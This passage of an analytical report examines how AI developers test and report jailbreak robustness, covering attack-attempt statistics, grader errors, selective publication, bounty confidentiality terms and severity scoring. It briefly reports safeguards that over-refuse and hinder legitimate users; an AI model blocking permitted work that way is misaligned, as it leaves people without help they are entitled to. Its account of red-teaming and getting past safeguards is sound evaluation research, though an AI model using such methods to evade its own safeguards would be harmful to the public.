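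These figures don't carry over directly to commercial products. The team tested each defence alone, while developers combine several. It also chose the attack it thought most likely to work in each case, which is the right way to find out whether someone can break a defence but doesn't estimate how often ordinary attackers would. Still, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats adaptive testing as necessary for credible safety claims. It cites a well-known defence that other researchers broke every time after making three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation.

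One advantage of a fixed set of attacks is that a tester can run it unchanged on every model. Every adaptive campaign is different, so a better score may only mean that the attackers did a worse job. OpenAI's attacks on GPT-5.6 fall between the two. They adjust to the model's answers during a conversation, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone redesigned them for the new model.

### How many attempts

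If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting through. A tester who wants a good score will therefore allow only one or a few attempts. Cost is a fair reason to limit attempts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out another, which is that a provider can more easily spot someone who sends many nearly identical requests.

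Comparisons between jailbreaks are misleading when the number of attempts differs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which had scored 89% and 31%. The first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a method that works on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once on 98% of requests. The team also repeated plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each on one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, and at least one attempt worked for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although it used a different grader.

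The formula also requires every request to be equally likely to succeed, which is rarely the case. If half the requests never work and the other half work 4% of the time, the average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts at each, the attacker has succeeded on about 49% of requests, not the 87% the formula gives.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. In this model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ, much more slowly than the simple formula implies. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from a simulation in the paper, the average success rate per attempt is about 9%. At that rate, the simple formula makes success within 100 attempts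 almost certain, while the beta model gives about 74%, rising to only 89% after 1,000 attempts.

Using data from 100 attempts per request, the team predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler baseline. It also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. One attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer that reports results for a single attempt may therefore misjudge which attack is the greater threat.

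### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs *n* attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failed attacks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

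The bound holds only for the kinds of attack in the sample, and only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were really 30 attacks repeated ten times each with almost identical results, they would give little more information than 30 trials, and the bound would rise to about 10%. The formula also needs a number of trials, so it can't give a bound for a clean result reported only in hours, such as Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5, which produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

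### How skilled an attacker

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) measured robustness by how long the institute's experts needed to break a model. They broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack they already knew. Another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours. Davies called this "a pretty rough metric" and said the team had broken every model it tried.

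A developer that gave the same experts one hour with the second model would probably have reported no jailbreaks. It could get a similar result by hiring less experienced testers or telling them less about the safeguards. The usual justification is that such tests are more realistic, since few criminals have the institute's skills. This is reasonable for attacks that each person has to work out alone, but weaker for universal jailbreaks, because one skilled person can find the technique and post it for everyone else.

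Nasr and colleagues note that security researchers conventionally assume the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario tested, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

OpenAI's system card shows how much a robustness score depends on the attacker. The success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 fell to 0% after the company added protections aimed at that attack. But OpenAI says the UK institute often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. The institute could see the exact wording of the content policy and live feedback from the classifiers, so a real attacker would probably need longer.

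### Which harmful requests

Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break them on other harmful topics. Developers have invested most in protecting a few dangerous areas. They have good reason to test those areas most, because the potential harm is greatest there, but they will also get their best scores there. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the developer names the topic.

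The wording of test requests also affects the score. Models refuse blunt requests more readily than ambiguous ones, so a set of blunt requests raises the score. Blunt requests are also easier to grade, because it is clear that the model should refuse them.

Some test sets include harmless requests that are labeled harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study. Models in that study had complied with 31% to 52% of these requests on the first try, without any jailbreak. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of ten requests about political activities, the team judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

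A developer is right to remove test requests that are not really harmful, but it can easily bias the score by reviewing only the requests on which the model failed. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 200 requests, a rate of 10%. The team reviews the 20 failures, decides that eight of those requests were not really harmful, and drops them. The rate falls to 12 out of 192, or 6.3%. If the team had reviewed all 200 requests by the same standard and dropped the same proportion, the rate would have been 12 out of 120, which is still 10%.

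Small test sets also make robustness scores noisier. Public jailbreak sets typically contain 100 to 500 requests, and Beyer and colleagues found studies that used as few as 40. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

### Bare model or full product

OpenAI ran its main jailbreak test on GPT-5.6 without the full production safeguards, which probably lowered the score. A tester who wanted a high score would switch on every classifier at its strictest setting. This is arguably also the better test, because real attackers face the whole product. Testing the bare model shows what would happen if the other safeguards failed.

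A product often has several versions, whose safeguards can differ. OpenAI's newest classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity, protect Sol and Terra but not the cheaper Luna. Vetted users in its trusted-access programmes face looser restrictions. Customers can therefore learn little about Luna or a vetted account from a score for Sol with every safeguard switched on.

A strict setting can also block harmless requests, which the robustness score doesn't measure. A safeguard that blocked every request would score 100%. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can hinder legitimate users. It plans to reduce this problem while keeping robustness high. That is sensible, but each time a developer loosens a safeguard after launch, its published score no longer describes the current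 product. Beyer and colleagues recommend that developers always report robustness together with the rate at which the system refuses harmless requests.

### Who or what grades the answers

Large tests produce far too many answers for people to read, so developers usually have another language model grade them. When the grader flags a harmless answer, the safeguard looks weaker than it is. When it misses a harmful one, the safeguard looks stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

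reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true attack success rate (not the α in the beta distribution), TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that attacks truly succeed half the time against two systems and that the grader judges 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives a reported attack success rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The reported rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the two systems are equally safe.

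Automated graders can be very inaccurate. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers checked 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful after attacks on four open-weight models. They judged only 1,437, about 22%, to be harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced sample. Checking whether graders agreed didn't help much, because they sometimes all made the same mistake. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

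Many published attack success rates are probably too high, which makes safeguards look weaker than they are. But the study's reviewers read only answers that the first grader had flagged, so the study can't show how many harmful answers the grader missed. Those misses make a safeguard look stronger than it is. A developer that rechecks only the answers that count against its model will also overlook them.

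Repeated attempts magnify false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfect safeguard will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Misses have a smaller effect in the other direction. A grader that misses half of all harmful answers turns a 2% failure rate per attempt into 1%, which lowers the 100-attempt figure from 87% to 63%. A person can estimate both error rates by checking a random sample of all the answers without knowing the grader's labels.

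### What counts as a success

A stricter definition of a successful attack gives the developer a better score. It might require an answer to be complete, accurate and usable, which is sensible because a menacing but useless answer helps nobody. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5.6 assesses whether an answer would meaningfully facilitate harm. The reviewers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a looser standard, counting partial compliance as harmful and not considering whether the instructions would work. A vague answer could therefore count as a safeguard failure under their standard but not under OpenAI's.

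OpenAI's universal jailbreak test used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker has to solve the whole task to score. A jailbreak that gets the model most of the way scores nothing, although a skilled attacker might be able to complete the rest.

The tester also has to decide how to combine repeated attempts at the same request. Most studies count an attack as successful if any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires every attempt to work, to measure how reliable an attack is. For an attack that works half the time, five attempts give a success rate of 97% under the first rule and 3% under the second. Reliability is worth measuring, since a cyberattack may need dozens of harmful answers in a row. But a developer that applied the second rule without explaining it could make a safeguard that fails half the time look almost perfect.

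### Which earlier model to compare with

Most readers can't tell whether a score of 90% is good, so they compare it with the previous model's score. A developer can make progress look larger by choosing a weak predecessor. It can also do so by reusing attacks that its testers found against the old model. Those attacks are already known to work on the old model, and the developer may since have trained the new one to resist them. New attackers might find both models equally easy to break. However, reusing the attacks ensures that both models face the same test. To compare them fairly, a developer could run the old attacks on both models and then give testers equal time to find new ones for each.

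OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of its older ones, not with the versions it originally launched. If it has strengthened an older model since launch, the new model's improvement will look smaller.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken some of them to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. They found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and often omit the calculation from their published code. In those cases, readers cannot tell whether the comparison is fair.

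### Two studies of how much design matters

Beyer and colleagues ran one published attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and varied only technical details on which careful researchers might differ, such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It was 47% without a system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The team also compared two popular graders on 5,269,564 answers. The graders' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

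The team also presents arguments against its own position, noting that small, imperfect tests cost little to run and still reveal large effects, and that machine learning has advanced for years on flawed benchmarks. These are good reasons to use such tests in research, where later work can correct mistakes, but they are less convincing when a company relies on one score to decide whether to release a model.

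In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a plan for his main experiment in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers from six leading models. The experiment compared direct questions with three scaffolds, which are software that wraps a model and organises its work. The tests covered social bias, flattery of the user, truthfulness and needless refusals. Because they did not cover jailbreaks, the results show how fragile safety scores can be in general but do not measure the fragility of jailbreak scores.

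Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the results. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. Switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the grading methods also differed.

Gringras then checked whether the map-reduce result depended on how he analysed the data. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, such as which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. In the main analysis, all 18 specifications showed a statistically significant drop in safety. A broader, exploratory analysis varied nine choices and produced 384 specifications, of which 256 included map-reduce. Safety fell in 249 of those, and the drop was significant in 233. The finding is therefore solid,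 but an analyst who wanted to report no significant drop could have chosen one of the other 23 specifications.

The choice of grader distorted the results more. Gringras examined five further findings and found that a simple keyword grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. A DeepSeek model's score appeared to fall by 14.2 points under the keyword grader but rose by 3.6 points under the language-model grader he had chosen in advance.

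Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in his own study. He built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Excluding that model from the results shrinks the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points, but the drop remains significant. He also describes a software bug that created a false gap of 48 points on one set of questions. He caught it by reading the raw answers next to their scores, which outsiders can't do with most system cards.

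### Why developers keep their attacks secret

A single score depends on both the strength of the safeguard and the strength of the attacks, and an outsider who can't see the attacks can't separate the two. Suppose a developer reports that 4% of attacks succeed. That could mean that every attack in its set has a 4% chance of working, or that nine-tenths of the set are old attacks that no longer work and the rest are new ones that work 40% of the time. An inventive attacker would get through the second system quickly.

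A robustness score depends partly on whether the developer trained the model on the attacks used in the test. OpenAI says that its biology refusal test included some synthetic prompts held out of training. It makes no such statement about the attacks in its main jailbreak test.

Developers have strong reasons to keep their test attacks secret. Published jailbreaks would help attackers, and might work on a competitor's product even after the developer has fixed the flaws they exploit. Publication would also spoil the test, because every developer could train on the attacks. Beyer and colleagues describe a defence that did well against attacks resembling those in its training but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently. A private set can also be larger than the public ones, and the same team calculated that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive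 on public data alone. Developers probably also don't want to give competitors a test set that was expensive to build.

Security engineers often distrust secrecy, because a good defence should hold even when attackers know how it works. This is a reason to publish the design of the safeguards, but it doesn't justify publishing working attacks, which can do harm as soon as someone copies them.

Developers therefore have a convincing reason to keep the attacks themselves secret, at least while they still work on some widely used model, but a much weaker reason to keep everything about them secret. A developer could say how many distinct attacks its set contains, when it collected them, whether it trained the model on them and how many attempts it allowed, without helping an attacker much. It could also run the set on an open-weight model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly. If the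 attacks failed there too, readers would know that the set was weak. If they succeeded, readers would know that the attacks could break at least one model, but not how they compare with the best a determined attacker could devise.

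## Which results are published and which are withheld

A developer can design every test fairly and still mislead readers by publishing only favorable results. Readers of a system card rarely know which tests the developer ran, so they usually can't tell when a result is missing. In economic theory, a seller gains nothing by withholding information if buyers treat silence as bad news, but buyers can do this only if they know what the seller could have disclosed.

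### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. He can be as vague as he likes but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples in the box therefore does best to state the exact number.

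If all AI developers ran one standard jailbreak test and everyone knew they had, a developer that scored 95 out of 100 would publish its score. Readers would then assume that the developers that had not published had done worse, so one that scored 90 would publish too. This would continue down the scale until only the developer with the lowest score had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, a legal ban on false statements would be enough to inform customers, and governments would have little need to require disclosure.

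Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything. Milgrom points out that for this to work, the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

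He also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A system card also has limited space, so a sceptical reader could assume that the omitted results are no better than the weakest one published. That would help only if the reader knew roughly how much the developer had left out.

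Unravelling also depends on buyers being able to check sellers' claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim that its safeguards are "robust" is similarly vague. The number of failures in a specified test is more like the diamond's weight, provided that outsiders can rerun the test. Where buyers can't verify quality directly, Grossman shows that they can infer it from a warranty, since a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that he expects them. Warranties work poorly for safeguards because most victims of a jailbreak would not be the developer's customers, and customers have little reason to insist on a warranty that protects other people.

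### Why developers can still stay silent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors can't be sure that the manager has any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

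A simple version for safeguards assumes that test scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A developer has run the test with probability *p*, and only the developer knows whether it has. When a developer says nothing, readers give it the average score of all silent developers. These include some that never ran the test, whose average would be 50, and some that are hiding a low score. A developer publishes only if its score beats what readers would otherwise assume. If *t* is the cut-off, as a fraction of the scale, then

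*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*],

which gives

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If readers are certain that the developer ran the test, every developer discloses its score, as in Grossman's market for apples. If readers think there is a 75% chance that the developer ran it, developers hide every score below about 33 out of 100. Half of the silent developers are then concealing a bad result, and the other half never ran the test. Even if readers are 99% sure, developers can hide scores below about 9.

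Readers in this model are exactly as suspicious as they should be, but real people are often less suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to share private information with receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. The receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses, and customers of AI developers are in a similar position because they seldom learn what a system card left out. Professional buyers may be warier than participants in a simple game, but the disclosures they read are also far more complicated.

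### Five tests and one published result

Milgrom suggested studying a salesman who holds an unknown number of pieces of data, but did not pursue the idea. That salesman closely resembles a developer that runs many tests and publishes some of the results.

Suppose a safeguard fails 3% of the time, and the developer tests it five times with 50 independent trials each. The chance that one test shows no failures is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. The chance that at least one of the five does is

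1 − (1 − 0.22)⁵ ≈ 71%.

Suppose a safeguard fails against about 3% of attacks, and its developer runs five tests of 50 attacks each. If the developer publishes only a test with no failures, it can truthfully write that the safeguard stopped all 50 attacks, but the five tests together would on average have shown seven or eight failures in 250 trials.

Even a reader who knows some statistics would be misled without knowing how the developer chose which test to publish. If the developer would have published the test whatever the result, 50 trials without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 6%, by the rule of three. If the developer ran five such tests and published only the best, that limit rises to about 9%. This is because, at a true failure rate of 6%, a single test has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the best of five has a 23% chance.

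Selective publication also makes it harder to tell a good safeguard from a mediocre one. If each developer runs one test, a safeguard that fails only 0.5% of the time is about 3.6 times as likely as this one to produce a clean result. If each developer runs five tests and publishes only the best result, the better safeguard is only 1.4 times as likely to have a clean result to publish, so a clean result does little to help a customer choose between them.

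An honest team could do this too, for example if it thought of the first four tests as rehearsals. Readers could correct for much of the problem if the developer said how many tests it ran.

### Selective reporting of capability scores

Most of the evidence on selective reporting in AI concerns what models can do. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large developers had been able to test several unreleased models privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

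If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would score about two standard errors above its true level. In practice, some variants are better than others, and trying many and releasing the best is ordinary product development. The winner's score misleads readers who take it for the score of a model tested once. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

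System cards leave similar room for selection. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues examined recent cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information about why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others. A developer could pick flattering measures or include comparisons only where its model wins, and readers would have no way to notice. The team did not count how often this happens, and it was arguing for its own reporting protocol.

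Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers had supplied none.

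Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the study. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the gaps may come from the databases and automated extraction that the team used, and different settings can produce different scores without any dishonesty. The study therefore shows that readers can rarely check a score, but it does not measure how often developers withhold one.

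### Safeguard results before and after mitigation

To judge a safeguard, readers need to know what the model can do without safeguards and what an attacker can get from it with them on. In early 2025, FAR.AI, the testing non-profit that Gleave runs, compared what developers had published. Its paper *Mind the Mitigation Gap* reports that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model, but only a risk rating for the newer model behind Deep Research. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less often, without saying how much less, and had published no results with the normal safeguards on. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on.

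Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, disclosed even less. Meta made one vague statement about weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1, Alibaba published basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

A result for the finished product alone doesn't show whether a low rate of dangerous help comes from a weak model or strong safeguards. Suppose a developer reports that its product gives dangerous help in 2% of attacks. The model might be capable of only 4% of the dangerous tasks, with safeguards that stop half of the attacks, or capable of 80% of the tasks, with safeguards that stop 97.5% of the attacks. Both products score 2% if capability and safeguard failures are independent. But if the developer of the weaker model upgrades it to 80% capability and keeps the same safeguards, the rate rises to 40%.

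Governments can use results from before mitigation to judge how much harm a stolen or fully jailbroken model could do, but not how hard the model is to jailbreak.

FAR.AI tested the combined approach on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote them as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they scored lower on the chemistry questions, so their safeguards had less knowledge to block. FAR.AI calls this a proof of concept, and the risk thresholds it applied were arbitrary.

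Those models are now far out of date, and developers have since reported more in some cases. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published two results for its strongest jailbreak: the share of cybersecurity tasks the model solved with blocking off, and the attack's success rate with the safeguards on. FAR.AI wanted paired results like these, though these cover only one jailbreak.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter, and about three-quarters of the 500 included safety information. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, with no description of how the model was tested or what kinds of attack weakened its safety behaviour.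 More popular models did not have better safety documentation, though the study measured this partly by counting keywords, a method that can score long disclaimers as highly as real test results.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has experts grade AI developers' safety practices. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates uneven testing and little outside input. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades combine many judgements and do not measure reporting on safeguards separately.

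None of these reviews found a developer suppressing a bad jailbreak result. They could hardly have done so, because they relied on published documents, which don't show tests that the developer never mentioned. There is good evidence that developers omit important information about safeguards, but it is largely unknown whether they omit it because it is unfavourable.

### Confidentiality terms and excluded findings

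Outsiders who find jailbreaks could supply the results that developers leave out, but many can report their findings only on the developer's terms. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay researchers for finding jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings without seeing the company's grading rubric.

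The agreements restrict researchers even after the company has fixed the flaw. In the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without ...". OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the researcher may warn the other companies.

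Terms like these let the developer choose which bounty results to publish. The developer can advertise that no one found a universal jailbreak, but if someone does find one, it can describe the result vaguely or leave it out, and the person who found the jailbreak can't correct the account. Readers can't infer anything from participants' silence, because the agreement requires it whatever the result.

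Some capable researchers may also refuse to take part. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. We can't tell from a few complaints how many good testers stay away, but each one who does makes it easier for the developer to report a clean result.

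Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, where they have them, and accept only conventional security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts. Such a company can truthfully report few security flaws without having learned anything about its safeguards. Researchers also run a legal risk, since trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks.

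Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution. It relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found they could flag a particular answer but not explain the technique behind it, and had no guarantee of a response. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

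Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can offer looser terms. It drops the NDA and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. They can also publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay them, and the channel covers only one model and one kind of harm.

### The security case for secrecy

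Developers keep their own test attacks secret mainly because publishing them would help attackers. That reason applies equally to jailbreaks that outsiders find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Both authors want much more disclosure, but they would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

Keeping a jailbreak secret can be reasonable even after a fix, because the technique may still work on other models, including open-weight ones that can't be recalled, and a small variation might get past the fix. Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, so the few months that researchers traditionally gave software vendors before publishing may sometimes be too short.

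Developers have only a weak security argument for concealing that a universal jailbreak exists. The news alone could encourage attackers to look for it, but OpenAI and Anthropic already warn that no model is likely to be completely resistant. Once a flaw is fixed, publishing the number of jailbreaks a bounty found, their severity and the repair times would give attackers little practical help, so a permanent ban on releasing those figures mainly protects the developer's reputation.

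Too much secrecy can also make people less safe. A researcher who can't get a response through official channels may publish the jailbreak to force the developer to fix it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well for it.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Developers usually grade the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, and a low grade can make an embarrassing failure look minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken the model's safeguards soon after launch, and Anthropic's reply that it wasn't a real jailbreak. The dispute over Amazon's later finding was similar. Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the finding's exact severity was still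 contested. Anthropic may have been right in both cases, but it had a large stake in the answer.

One source of disagreement is what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer it calls the safety margin. It treats a jailbreak that reaches only into this buffer as minor, and on June 30 it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in that category. This is sensible engineering, because the buffer exists to absorb small failures. But Anthropic also decides where the buffer ends and serious harm begins, and it could be tempted to move that boundary once it knows what a jailbreak has unlocked.

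Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, similar to one that security engineers already use for software vulnerabilities. The early draft that Anthropic published covers only cyber jailbreaks and rates them from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grader scores four criteria and adds the results. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below, so a one-level disagreement matters a lot.

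| Criterion | What raises the score | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, especially if it speeds up experts | Which tools and models to compare with, and how much expert checking the answers need |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or attack | How many tasks to try, and whether two tasks are really different |
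| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and skill to turn it into an attack | How skilled and persistent to assume the attacker is |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | How likely others are to find it, and whether the person who reported it will keep it secret |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the grading at CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. One that did so today would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

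This is a reasonable measure of how much harm a jailbreak adds, but it poorly measures how well the safeguard works, since the safeguard failed equally in both cases. The score also depends on other companies. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, comparable jailbreaks of Anthropic's models are rated less severe, even if Anthropic hasn't improved its own safeguards.

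A jailbreak can score zero on discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, so a developer may be able to lower a flaw's severity level by having the researcher sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy does make the technique less dangerous for the moment, but someone else may find it independently. A reader who sees only the final severity level can't tell how much of it reflects the safeguard and how much reflects the researcher's silence.

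Adding the scores hides other differences. A powerful jailbreak that is secret and hard to use can receive the same total as a mediocre one that anyone could use. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would want to know which kind it faced, so developers should publish the four scores as well as the level.

The draft guards against lenient grading by making the calculated level a minimum, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another one. However, a developer can still be lenient when scoring the four criteria. A trial in which outside experts independently scored the same jailbreaks would show how much room for judgement remains.

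Anthropic has invited criticism and acknowledges that any scoring method will be imperfect. Even a rough public scale is better than a private one, because critics can say which scores they disagree with and why.

### A proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over grading reports. Their proposed clearinghouse would accept reports all year, verify who submitted them and assess their severity with a common rubric and help from specialists. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish the finding and would pay them a reward funded by the participating developers.

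Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It brings researchers and vendors together, coordinates repairs and publishes advisories, and no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. The US government is also setting up a separate clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

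The proposed clearinghouse would help readers of system cards most by publishing statistics on how often researchers had found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took. A developer could then no longer omit reported jailbreaks from its own account and hope that readers would assume there were none. The figures would need careful interpretation, because a popular model attracts more attackers and so probably more reports. They would also exclude the developer's internal tests, which only the developer can disclose.

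The plan has practical weaknesses. A collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a tempting target for thieves. Developers would pay the rewards and help write the rubric, which would give them influence over the organisation that grades their failures. Companies that fear legal liability might decline to join.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest changes that developers could make immediately. An NDA could let researchers report a jailbreak to governments and other affected companies, and describe it in general terms after the developer fixes it. Developers could publish their grading rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics, so outsiders could see which developers regularly overruled experts.

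## What outside testers find

Outside testers have broken some safeguards that developers described as strong and failed to break others. Neither result is easy to interpret, because an outside test usually differs from the developer's own in several ways besides who runs it.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

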